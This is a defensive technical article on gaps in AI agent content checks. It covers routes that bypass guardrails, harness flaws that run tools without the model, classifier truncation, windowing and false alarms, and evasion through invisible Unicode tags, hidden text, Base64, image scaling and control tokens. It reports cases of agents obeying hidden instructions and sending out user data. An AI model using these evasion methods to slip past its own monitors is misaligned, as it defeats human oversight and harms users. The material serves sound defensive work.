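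Attaching a check to every function tool still leaves gaps. Arcjet, a company that sells such checks, wraps the function that executes a developer's own tools. Arcjet's *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* lists what doesn't pass through that function: tools that OpenAI hosts, MCP servers, handoffs to other agents, agents used as tools, and tools that operate a computer or command line. If the assistant browsed with a hosted tool, the supplier's page would never pass through the wrapper.

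Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI applications, can check content at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. According to Microsoft's overview, the two tool points are in preview and available only for agents. An agent without a guardrail (Microsoft's word for a named set of checks) inherits the one on its underlying model. Tool checks don't run on models, so that guardrail may well lack them. Microsoft lists missing tool controls in its troubleshooting advice as one reason harmful content can pass through tools.

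A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail looks for violent content only in user input and output, so Foundry scans the user's query and the final answer, but not the data the agent sends to a tool or the tool's reply. Microsoft says checks at those two points, even when switched on, work only for tools that support moderation. Some controls, including spotlighting, have no effect on agents, although an administrator can still add spotlighting to an agent's guardrail.

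The kind of attack a check detects matters as well as where the check runs. Foundry distinguishes attacks in the user's prompt from attacks in documents, which include web pages and emails. Microsoft scans for document attacks at user input and at tool response. Its summary of the default safety policies lists user prompt injection among the risks covered, but an attack in a product review would be a document attack. The operator of the pump assistant should confirm that detection of document attacks is on for tool responses.

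The names and number of check points vary even within one company. Besides the four in Foundry, Microsoft has five in its open Agent Control Specification (input, model, state, tool execution and output) and eight in its Agent Governance Toolkit. agentgateway (2026), the project behind a gateway for agent traffic, explains that the toolkit's check before each model call covers messages, context and tool definitions. From the network, the gateway can cover the four points before and after each model call and each tool call. Other software has to cover startup, user input, final output and shutdown. The operator therefore still has to match each point a product supports to a row of the inventory.

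### Routes that avoid the check

Text saved in memory can enter the system long before the model reads it. The assistant might save the supplier's delivery terms in March and load them in June, through a storage component rather than the browsing tool. A check on tool output would miss the text in June unless the storage component also counts as a tool. If other software can write to the same store, checking only what the assistant saves would miss what that software adds.

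*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Zenity Labs obtained the cloud credentials of one publicly reachable agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. With those credentials, they could reach the memory, private conversations and stored keys of every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. AWS doesn't consider this a vulnerability, but Zenity says AWS narrowed the overly broad default role sometime between June and the end of September 2026. Operators who trust memory because their own agent wrote it should find out which other agents and people can write there. They can inspect what the agent reads back from memory at the separate checkpoint for state in Microsoft's specification.

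Error messages can carry outside text too. If the supplier's site rejects a request, the browsing tool may pass part of the site's error page to the model so that the model can try something else. Some software handles failures in separate code, so a check attached to successful results never receives this text. The inventory therefore needs at least one item designed to fail.

Error handling can also interfere with a check's verdict. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* tells developers to return an explicit rejection rather than raise an exception (a signal that a program has hit an error), because OpenAI's kit may catch the exception in its default error handling. If a developer uses exceptions to mean "block", the agent may treat some of them as ordinary tool failures.

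Sub-agents create further handovers. When a purchasing agent reads the supplier's page and reports to the main assistant, its report can contain text from the page, and the main assistant may trust that text because it came from another agent. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied attacks that pass between cooperating Bedrock agents and confirmed that AWS's built-in check for prompt attacks stopped every attack the group had tried. So an existing check can work well on this route if the operator enables it there. It is safest to treat a sub-agent's report as tool output that needs the same check as a web page.

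### Tools that ran without the model

When a model calls a tool, it only writes a request. The surrounding software, often called a harness, runs the tool. Many content checks are attached to the model and inspect its inputs or outputs, so they protect the tools only if every tool request comes from the model.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a managed harness that runs this loop for customers. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (4 August 2026) describes a flaw in the harness. The loop could accept a tool request supplied by the caller and run the tool without invoking the model, so checks attached to the model did not run. The caller had to be an authenticated user and could run only the tools configured on that harness.

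AWS fixed the flaw on its own servers by 31 July. The service now rejects such requests from callers before they reach the loop, and customers who use the managed harness don't have to do anything. But trackr.live's *CoreBreak* says that people who run the loop themselves, with the open-source Strands Python SDK or AgentCore Runtime, have to write their own validation. It gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

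AWS credits Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi with reporting this flaw, which they presented with related ones under the name CoreBreak. *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, an article from the software security company Veracode, stresses that their work was separate from prompt injection. The vulnerable software accepted something that looked like a tool instruction from the model without checking where it came from, so a better injection classifier would have made no difference.

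The related flaw in Google's ADK was in how it handles confirmations, where a tool waits for approval before it runs. According to Google's description in NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), someone able to alter or add to a session's history could forge a confirmation and run an unauthorised tool. ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Google scored the severity at 9.3 and, according to trackr.live, released a fix in ADK for Python 2.5.0 on 16 July.

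Failing to compare the arguments matters even when the approval is genuine. If the office manager approves a $580 payment to a supplier, the approval should apply to that amount and that supplier. A system that records only "approved" can't check whether the payment it is about to make is the one the manager saw.

Vercel, a company that makes web development tools, had a similar problem in software that connects coding agents to tools on the host computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* covers the version for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A relay between the host and the agent's sandbox (an isolated area for running code) checked too loosely whether callers were legitimate, so untrusted code in the sandbox could use the host's tools without a request from the model. GitHub, which supplied the entry, rated the flaw 6.3, well below the other two. The attack required a Linux system, an active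 session with host tools and untrusted code already running in the sandbox.

From version 1.0.29, the repaired relay accepts a request only if its tool name and input match those of a tool call that the software has observed the model make. Each authorisation is short-lived and works once. According to NVD, Vercel made the same change for another coding agent, OpenCode, in version 1.0.28. The change ties each action to a particular decision by the model, but it doesn't establish that the decision was sound. A model that has followed an injected instruction would still get its authorisation.

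Other products have had simpler gaps in the checks between caller and tool. GitHub's *GHSA-4PCG-253R-RF9W* (2026), an advisory on the chat application Open WebUI, reports that users could name server tools in a request and the application ran them without checking the users' permissions. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* involved a tool that ran operating system commands and normally asked a human to approve them. The check was in the right place, but the model could change a setting that switched it off. A check's settings should therefore be kept where the model can't change them.

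### Every access must be checked

These systems broke the principle of complete mediation, which requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It is one of eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They pictured protection as a wall around each object, with one door and a guard. In the AgentCore flaw, the check was at the model, but there was another way to reach the tools.

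Saltzer and Schroeder drew several conclusions from the rule, most of which also apply to agents. A system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which the harnesses lacked. The rule also applies during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For an agent, that includes loading memory, handling errors and resuming a task that was waiting for approval. They were also sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

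Content checks fit the rule imperfectly. An authority check looks up whether a user may open a file and gets a definite answer, but a classifier can misjudge text even after reading all of it. Running a classifier on every access also adds delay, such as the 10 seconds in Datadog's demonstration. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A reasonable compromise is to enforce fast, fixed rules inside every tool that can do damage and to run slower classifiers only where text from strangers enters.

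Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, helps with tools added later. Access should depend on explicit permission, so that a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly. An operator can apply this by letting the agent use only tools registered with a check. If a colleague connects a new mail tool and forgets the check, the tool doesn't work, and the price list stays unread until someone adds the check.

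The data-path inventory starts from a source and moves towards the model, so it would not have uncovered the AgentCore flaw, which involved no document. Operators also need to work backwards from each tool and list everything that can start it. For the payment tool, the list might contain the main assistant, a purchasing sub-agent, the page where the manager approves a waiting order, and a test script a developer left in place. A $600 limit on the model's output covers only the main assistant, but the same limit inside the payment tool applies to all four.

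## Checking content that is longer than the check can read

Even if every route to the model passes through a check, the check may read only part of a long document. The supplier's 10,000-token page is short for a model that drives an agent, but many prompt-injection classifiers accept only 512 tokens. A check that stops after the first 512 tokens covers about 5% of the page.

### Why the check reads less than the model

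Classifiers are small because they run so often. Buying the pump takes six to nine checks, and each can delay the agent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open family of safety classifiers, lists memory, throughput and false alarms as the main constraints on a model that must run on every request. Longer input makes each run slower. Most of these classifiers are transformers, which compare every token with the others, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

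Training is another reason, because a classifier is most reliable on inputs like its training examples, which are usually short. HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens and report that most guard models work with a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Liu ran each one as its documentation describes, including how it handles long input.

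| Context length | Detectors | What happens to longer input | Share of the supplier's page in one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | Ten, including PIGuard and Meta's three Prompt Guard models | The Prompt Guard models score it in 512-token segments; the other seven cut it | 5% |
| 1,024 tokens | Sheltron | Sheltron scores it in overlapping windows | 10% |
| 2,048 tokens | Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs and two Sentinel models | All four cut it | 20% |

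Eleven of the fifteen therefore ignore everything beyond their context length. A larger model doesn't necessarily read more. Liu also used two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as judges. The code around them cut each tool output to 6,000 characters, or about 1,500 tokens, although both models can read far longer texts. An operator should check the surrounding software for such limits as well as the model's documentation.

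### What truncation leaves out

If a check truncates its input, an "allow" looks the same whether the classifier read 5% of the page or all of it, so nobody notices the gap unless the software reports it. A simple safeguard is to have the check return the number of tokens it received and the number it scored with each verdict, and to accept an "allow" only when the two match. The check has to count both with its own tokeniser, because the agent's model may split the same page into a different number of tokens.

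Instructions also take up some of the context length. Prismor, one of the detectors in the table, is a small language model that receives the text inside a chat template. The method in its documentation cuts the whole prompt at 512 tokens. On long inputs, this removes the end of the template, where the model is supposed to begin its answer. To keep the template intact, Liu shortened only the text.

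Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Rapid Response* with Llama Guard 2, which has an 8,192-token limit. Its template had instructions at both ends, so they cut the middle out of prompts that were too long. This kept the classifier working as intended, but it would leave at least 1,808 tokens of a 10,000-token page unread, and those might include the customer reviews.

### Refusing or withholding the unread part

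An operator can close the gap without changing the classifier by withholding from the model any text the check didn't read. One way is to refuse anything over the limit, as AWS advises for most oversized web requests. A detector with a 2,048-token limit would then reject the supplier's page, and the purchase would stop. This works for data that should be short, such as a stock level or a delivery confirmation, where unusual length alone is suspicious. It is much less practical for an agent that reads contracts or research papers. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests on long documents, notes that a single academic paper can exceed 10,000 tokens.

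The alternative is to pass on only the part the check read. The browsing tool would return the first 2,048 tokens of the page and drop the rest. The verdict would then cover everything the model receives, but the price might be in the part the tool dropped. The tool also has to pass on the exact text the check scored, because "the first 2,048 tokens" is a different passage for each tokeniser.

A more useful version returns the page in sections. The tool checks each section before returning it, and the agent asks for the next one if it needs more. The assistant might find the price in the first section and never load the reviews. Better still, the tool could return only the product name, price and stock level, which would probably fit into 512 tokens. But if the agent reads every section, it ends up with the whole page in its context, while the check has only read one section at a time. Checking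 in windows has the same limitation.

### Scoring the text in windows

HaloGuard's classifier judges whether a prompt is unsafe and comes in two sizes, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Its developers consider it unsafe to truncate a long input at either end, and propose a sliding window instead. The software takes a fixed-length window from the start of the text, moves forward by a fixed number of tokens (the stride), takes the next window, and continues to the end. The classifier judges each window separately, and one unsafe window is enough to flag the whole input.

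For a text of *L* tokens, windows of *W* tokens and a stride of *S*, the number of passes is

*N* = 1 + ⌈(*L* − *W*) / *S*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In HaloGuard's example, a 4,096-token window advances by 2,048 tokens. For the supplier's page, (10,000 − 4,096) / 2,048 is about 2.9, so the classifier needs four passes. The fourth window starts 6,144 tokens into the page and reaches the end. Because of the overlap, the classifier processes about 16,000 tokens to cover 10,000.

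With overlapping windows, any passage of up to *W* − *S* tokens appears whole in at least one window. With HaloGuard's window and stride, that limit is 2,048 tokens, enough for several long reviews. If the windows don't overlap, a boundary can split even a short sentence, and each half may look harmless. A smaller stride keeps longer passages whole but needs more passes. An operator can change the stride without retraining the classifier.

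The window in this example is more than three times as long as the longest input HaloGuard was trained on. The HaloGuard report also mentions a 1,024-token window with a stride of 512, which stays within the training range but would take 19 passes for the same page. The published error rates don't show which is better, because they come from seven collections of prompts and don't isolate the effect of the window. Anyone considering the longer window, which needs fewer passes, should first test whether the classifier is as accurate on 4,096 tokens as on 1,000.

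With enough hardware, four passes can run in parallel and take less than four times as long as one, but they still use at least four times the computing power. HaloGuard's developers intend the sliding window mainly for asynchronous monitoring, in which the classifier reads the text without holding up the request. This helps discover abuse and improve the rules, but it wouldn't stop the office assistant from paying for the pump unless the payment tool waited for the result.

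#### False alarms add up

Each extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags a harmless window with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless document of *N* windows with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Prompt Guard splits the supplier's page into 20 windows of 512 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1% per window, the formula gives a chance of at least one false positive of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A detector that seems accurate on short texts would then stop nearly one in five harmless pages of this length.

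The errors aren't independent, though. The windows of one page share an author, a subject and a format, and overlapping windows share some of the same text. If the classifier mistakes the style of a technical manual for commands, it will probably do so in many windows of that manual, so the false alarms fall on fewer documents. With a 1% false alarm rate in each of 20 windows, the document rate can be anywhere from 1%, if the errors always fall on the same documents, to 20%, if no document ever has more than one. Clustering usually pulls the rate below the 18% expected from independent errors, but only a test on the operator's own documents can show how far.

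In a more extreme case, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector, DeFuse, that divides a 2,000-word document into 402 windows, or roughly one for every five words. At 1% per window, the formula gives a document-level rate of 98%. This is likely an overestimate, because neighbouring windows must share most of their text. The detector could still tell harmful documents from harmless ones at this length, with an AUROC of 0.9978, close to the figure for short emails. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. However, a fixed score cut-off of 0.5 performed worse as documents got longer.

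The cut-off should therefore depend on the number of windows, *N*. To keep the document-level rate at a target *α*, the formula requires a per-window rate of 1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*N*). For a target of 1% and 20 windows, that is about 0.05% per window, twenty times stricter than before. Because real errors cluster, this cut-off is stricter than necessary and misses attacks that a looser one would catch. It is better to set the cut-off for each document length the agent handles, using harmless documents of that length.

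Tests on short text can greatly understate how often a check raises false alarms on long documents. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's simulated agent tasks, but between 41% and 95% of the harmless long documents in the four tasks of *LongPIBench*. The two sets of text differ in kind as well as length, so checking long documents in windows can't explain the whole gap.

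#### How to combine the scores

Flagging a document when any window exceeds the cut-off is the same as using the highest score. Other rules produce fewer false alarms but can miss a short attack. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and the supplier's page has 20 windows. One window contains a malicious review and scores 0.90, while the others score 0.04 each. A check that uses the highest score flags the page. The average of all 20 scores is only 0.083, and the average of the two highest is 0.47, so a check that uses either average allows the page.

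If the windows overlapped by half, the review would usually appear in two of them, and both might score about 0.90. Averaging the top two scores would then also flag the page. A rule for combining scores has to suit the amount of overlap, so an operator who reduces the overlap to save computing time may weaken detection without noticing.

### Using a check with a longer context

An alternative to windows is a check that can read the whole page at once. Many guard models based on larger language models can do this, but they become less reliable as the text grows. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models, counting strict and loose settings separately. It placed short labelled samples inside harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the models flagged 76% of the harmful samples at the shortest length and 25% at the longest, while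 their accuracy on harmless samples hardly changed.

The models in this average differed widely. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to 0.1%, while the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%. At the longest length, the software also couldn't parse a verdict from about 40% of WildGuard's answers. For an agent that can spend money, such an answer should count as a block.

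To separate the effect of length from that of surrounding text, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole space with copies of the same harmful sample. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original loss came from diluting a little harmful text with a lot of harmless text. In a further test on six models, detection rose from 48% to 70% when the input contained only the harmful passage, and fell to 24% when it contained an equal amount of random filler instead. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part remains, and a check that truncates cannot ensure that.

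Dilution can matter in short texts too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that one detector scored an instruction at 0.523 when it appeared alone but at 0.070 inside an ordinary document.

Splitting text into windows is one remedy for dilution, since a harmful sentence makes up a larger share of a window than of a page. Chen and colleagues used windows of 64 to 512 words, choosing the size according to the length of the text. On the longest texts, the average F1 score of six models rose from about 40 to 79. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses harmful samples or raises false alarms. The model first reads the whole text and checks the windows only if it finds nothing harmful, so much of the harmless material goes through the model twice. Models that already coped well with long text gained little. The samples contained harmful content rather than prompt injections, so the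 size of the improvement may not carry over to an injection detector.

#### An audit of kNNGuard

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines why one check, kNNGuard, fails on long inputs. Unusually, kNNGuard needs no training. It stores 50 examples of allowed prompts and 50 of rejected ones, and compares each new prompt with them in two ways. The first method runs the prompt through a language model and records the model's internal state at the last token, at nine layers. The second uses a small encoder to turn the prompt into a single list of numbers. Each method scores the prompt using the labels of the 13 most similar examples, giving closer examples more weight. The final score comes from the more confident method, or from a blend if the two are about equally confident.

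Ronchetti tested kNNGuard with two language models of about 4 billion parameters. Each test used roughly 250 to 300 prompts in each of three groups: up to 256 tokens, 257 to 1,000, and more than 1,000, with the longest at 6,459. For harmful content, the first method's AUROC fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 on long ones, close to guessing. A language model's internal state shifts as the text gets longer, and all the stored examples were short, so the states of long prompts were not directly comparable with them. A single state at the end of a long text also retains little information about a harmful passage much earlier in the text.

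The encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, yet it did well on the long harmful prompts, with an AUROC of 0.785. In this benchmark, signs of harm ran through the whole prompt, and the first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally informative. A benchmark like this can't show the danger of truncation. Testing for that requires content such as a product page with one malicious review near the end, where the first 256 tokens contain no sign of the attack.

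Ronchetti then tried several fixes for the long prompts. Adding a second set of stored examples, all of them long, raised the first method's AUROC to 0.722 and the combined score's from 0.721 to 0.886. Recording the internal state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the first method's AUROC further, to 0.828. The combined score's AUROC was lower in that version, 0.853, because Ronchetti had also switched to an encoder that did worse on this task. The extra readings need no extra passes through the language model, since it already produces a state at every token as it processes text from left to right.

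Averaging the top two scores did slightly better here than taking the highest (0.828 against 0.815), possibly because the harmful material was spread out and could be detected in several readings. This result is only weak support for averaging the top two scores on web pages, where an injection may be a single sentence.

### Full coverage is not one joint reading

When windows cover the whole page, the classifier reads every sentence but never sees the whole page at once. Suppose the supplier's page gives the pump's price as $580 with an asterisk, and a note 6,000 tokens later explains that marked prices exclude a $45 delivery charge. The operator has a second model check whether the purchase stays within $600. With 4,096-token windows, no window contains both the price and the note, so each one looks fine. The agent's own model has the whole page and could work out that the total is $625.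 Combining the scores differently wouldn't help the check, because no score is based on both the price and the note.

Ronchetti's second test measured this problem without an attacker. The task was to judge whether an answer agrees with a source passage, and each input contained the passage, a question and the answer, in that order. The encoder's 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in every long input. Recording the language model's state every 256 tokens didn't help either. The first method's AUROC fell from 0.607 to 0.562, a drop that could be due to chance. All but the last of these readings came before the answer, so they couldn't reflect whether it agreed with the passage.

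Giving every window the information it needs for comparison could help. Ronchetti tried this with the encoder by attaching the question and answer to each piece of the passage. The results stayed near chance, but the encoder had done no better on short inputs that it could read in full, so this is weak evidence about whether the idea works. A capable second model might well do better with the manager's request and the $600 limit in every window, but it would still miss a connection between two distant parts of the page.

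*AprielGuard* (2025) describes another guard model and a separate test set of long inputs, built because many risks appear only across a long document or conversation. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that several widely used guard models can let a long prompt through even though the protected model still understands its harmful meaning.

A long-context model can connect the price with the delivery charge, but it may overlook a single bad sentence among thousands of harmless ones. Checking the page in windows makes that sentence easier to find but loses the connection between the price and the charge. For the pump, the operator could check the windows when the page arrives and have a long-context model read the whole page once, just before the payment. That would add one slow check per purchase. An assistant that only compares prices could probably do without the whole-page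 check.

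## Checking the form of the content that the model reads

A check that covers all 10,000 tokens of the supplier's page can still misjudge it if the model reads the page in a different form. The forms can differ even when the check and the model receive the same bytes, because each uses its own software to turn bytes into characters, turn characters into tokens and shrink large images. A person who reviews the page in a browser may see a third version.

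### Characters that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters with no shape. Some join or separate neighbouring letters, and others set the direction of writing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. 130 of them had no visible effect, although some may show up in other browsers or editors.

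Many of the recent reports on AI products concern the Unicode range of tag characters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that these characters have a legitimate use in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which consist of a black flag followed by tag characters that name the region. But tag characters can also spell out English text that screens don't display. According to Trend Micro, some models split these characters into tokens they recognise and can then recover the original text.

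Some characters don't appear on screen when a program displays the text, but the model's tokeniser still receives them. An office manager looking over a supplier's page would therefore miss them. A content check may also miss them, depending on its software. AWS found that models and programming environments such as Python and Java can interpret the same sequence of characters in very different ways.

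Vendors have responded differently. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* showed that Amazon's coding assistant followed instructions in tag characters. AWS reported the problem resolved as of 8 August 2025 but said it would issue no public advisory, so users had to make sure they were running the latest version. Google declined to act on a similar report about Gemini, its AI assistant. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes the attack, which uses calendar invitations whose titles look normal to the user but contain extra text for Gemini. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* says Google didn't consider this a security bug because it "can only result in social engineering". That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent with a payment tool, which can act on the text without the attacker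 having to persuade a person.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Without tools or decoding instructions, they followed it at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running Python code, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. When the prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

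Someone who controls only a product review can't normally put such an explanation in the system prompt, so the low figures better fit the case of the supplier's page. The high figures are relevant if an attacker can also write a tool description. Newer models may behave differently, but giving a model a code tool clearly makes invisible text more dangerous.

### Text that styling hides

A web page can contain text that the browser doesn't show, perhaps because its colour matches the background. Converting the page to plain text removes the styling that hid the words but keeps the words themselves, so the model can read them. For the supplier's page, the browsing tool does this conversion.

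PDFs pose the same problem. A PDF stores text along with instructions for drawing it, and many extractors collect the text without checking whether a reader could see it. A scanned PDF may also contain an image of each page and a separate layer of searchable text, which may not match the image.

Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) describes how Marco Figueroa, who manages Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, showed that an email could carry hidden instructions to Gemini for Workspace without any link, script or attachment. A mail filter that looks only for those three would find nothing. There is no single bug to patch in a case like this, because the mail program and the converter each work as designed.

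A content check that reads the converted text receives the hidden words but not the fact that they were hidden, which would be a useful warning sign. The browsing tool could label the text as hidden and send the label to the check. This is better than dropping everything a reader can't see, because pages hide some text for good reasons, such as descriptions for blind users or delivery terms behind a "show more" button. If the $45 delivery charge for the pump were in such a section, the assistant would need to read it.

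### Encoded text

Base64 is a common way of encoding binary data as text. A rule that searches for suspicious words will miss them in Base64, but a capable model can often decode it without tools. Comparing hashes of the checked copy and the copy the model reads wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two copies are identical and the decoding happens inside the model.

In October 2025, AWS published advice on encoded attacks for users of its Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS News Feed (2025), the advice has three layers: checking what the model generates, detecting prompt attacks that ask for encoded output, and blocking encodings outright. These are configurable options rather than a repair to the service, so an operator has to check which ones are on.

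Anthropic changed its checks after finding a related weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an older system in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read only the model's answer. Human testers got past it by splitting up requests or having the model disguise its answers. Some disguised answers made sense only when read with the question.

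The new classifier reads the answer together with the conversation. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. The new rate is about half the old one, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The new classifier also needed 50% more computing power. The tests concerned users seeking information about weapons, but a check on tool output may also need the surrounding context to understand a passage.

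Models also perform worse on disguised text. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly in plain text, but only 32.3% and 49% under two methods of disguise. The wide gap between the two methods suggests that an operator can't rely on the disguise to make an attack fail.

The simplest defence is to decode the formats the pipeline recognises and check the result. If the model decodes something with a code tool, the plain text appears in the tool output and can be checked there. If the model decodes the text internally, there is no tool output to check.

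### Images that shrink on the way to the model

Software around a model often shrinks large images before passing them to the model. Each pixel in the smaller image combines several pixels from the original, so details can disappear and new patterns can appear. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated images that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions after shrinking. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and command-line tool, and on another company's AI product, Genspark.

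In the command-line demonstration, the agent sent the user's calendar data to an outside address. It could do so because its connection to other services approved every tool call automatically. Users of another affected product, Google's Vertex AI Studio, couldn't see the change because the interface displayed the full-size image.

Trail of Bits reported no fix from the vendors. It recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing the user the version the model receives. It advises against just switching to a safer shrinking method, because the problem extends beyond the three common methods it studied.

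A content check should also copy an image only after it has been resized for the model. If the supplier's page includes a large photograph of the pump, the browsing tool should shrink it, check the smaller version and send that same version to the model. The model's provider may shrink images again on its own servers. The operator can prevent this by keeping images below the size at which the provider shrinks them.

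### Tokens and control markers

Before a model processes text, its tokeniser splits the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number. Developers usually build this vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in sample text. Different samples and vocabulary sizes lead to different merges, so "centrifugal" might be one token for one model and three for another.

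For ordinary words, differences between tokenisers mainly affect length limits. They matter more for rare characters. One tokeniser may have a token for an invisible character, while another may represent it as several bytes. The tokenisers of some small classifiers discard control characters altogether, so the classifier never receives them even though the check's software does.

Graves found that models from different providers responded differently to instructions hidden in invisible characters. With a code tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of instructions in one encoding and almost none in a second. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in the second and 48% to 68% in the first. Graves suggests that tokenisers or training data explain the difference, but didn't test either explanation. An operator who switches the agent to another model should therefore repeat the tests with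 invisible characters, even if the check stays the same.

Chat templates use control tokens to mark, for example, where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. Some tokenisers convert the written form of such a token into the real one, even when it appears in ordinary text. If a customer's review contained that text, the model might receive a boundary that the developer never put there. Unicode normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the text consists of ordinary visible characters already in standard form.

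Developers who run their own model can tokenise outside text with recognition of control tokens switched off, then insert the result into the template. Before running the model, the software can count the control tokens and block the prompt if there are more than the template should produce. With a hosted model, the provider controls this step, so the operator has to rely on the provider's documentation and on tests.

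Text that imitates a marker can influence the model even when it is encoded as ordinary tokens. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, cite experiments in which models internally represented injected text as coming from the role it imitated. A content check therefore still has to judge such text, which also appears in harmless places such as programming manuals.

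### Normalise, check, pass on the result

The remedy is to rewrite the data before checking it, as strict normalisers do with web requests. This takes four steps.

1. Normalise the data into the form the model will receive. For the supplier's page, this means decoding the bytes, extracting the text, decoding recognised encodings, removing or replacing unwanted invisible characters, and shrinking the images.
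2. Check the result.
3. Pass on exactly that result. The agent software inserts the saved text into the prompt and never goes back to the original, which avoids the problem of pages that change between two fetches.
4. Reject what the software can't normalise, such as invalid bytes, a damaged PDF, or data encoded more times than a set limit.

A standard library function is rarely enough for the first step. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* warns that NFKC, a standard form of Unicode normalisation, leaves tag characters in place, so the software has to remove them explicitly. Removing only that range misses other invisible characters. A list of permitted characters is safer because it excludes any character its author didn't think of.

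AWS examined a commonly suggested Java function that removes tag characters in a single pass and found that it can create new ones. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and removing some of these characters can join two leftover halves into a new one. AWS's corrected version repeats the removal until the text stops changing. Its Python version needs only one pass because Python stores text differently. Both versions also delete stray halves, since many models can piece them together.

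The software should likewise repeat the whole first step until a pass changes nothing, and only then run the check. Decoding can reveal new invisible characters, which the software then has to remove as well.

Cleaning also removes evidence. A page that contained hundreds of tag characters is suspicious even if the remaining text is harmless. trackr.live recommends scanning the raw data before normalisation and recording the number and position of such characters. This scan can flag a page, but the decision to allow it must still come from the check on the normalised text.

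Some products can block text but can't clean it. For example, AWS suggests a rule in Bedrock Guardrails that detects tag characters, but notes that it can only block or flag a message. This suits the supplier's page, where a legitimate tag character would be rare, but would suit a chat service with Scottish customers less well because the Scottish flag emoji contains tag characters.

### What normalisation breaks

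AWS's functions turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, which AWS considers a minor loss for most businesses. Removing every zero-width character does more damage. Graves points out that Indic scripts need joining characters and that many emoji use them to combine several symbols. Persian also uses an invisible character to keep letters apart inside some words. A filter can allow these characters next to the letters or emoji that need them and reject them elsewhere, but someone has to write and test those rules for each script.

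NFKC can change numbers because it turns superscript digits into ordinary ones. A capacity of 10³ litres on the supplier's page would become 103 litres. NFC, a milder form, keeps superscripts but also keeps more variants of the same letter, which the check must then handle. For technical documents, NFC with an explicit list of permitted characters is usually better.

Source code needs separate handling because changing any character may change what the program does. If a coding agent reads a cleaned file and writes it back, it may alter parts of the file that nobody asked it to touch. An editing tool that searches the original file for an exact passage from the cleaned copy may also fail to find it. The software can replace each invisible character with a visible code, rather than delete it, in the copy that the check and the model read. The editing tool then has to convert the codes in unchanged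 passages back to the original characters when it saves the file.

Blocking all encoded data would stop a lot of ordinary traffic. Web pages embed small images in Base64, and signatures and certificates use similar encodings. The supplier's price list arrives as an encoded attachment, so the mail tool should decode it and check the extracted text. If the model doesn't need the content, as with a certificate, the tool can replace it with a short placeholder. AWS advises customers to test its blocking rules on their expected traffic before relying on them.

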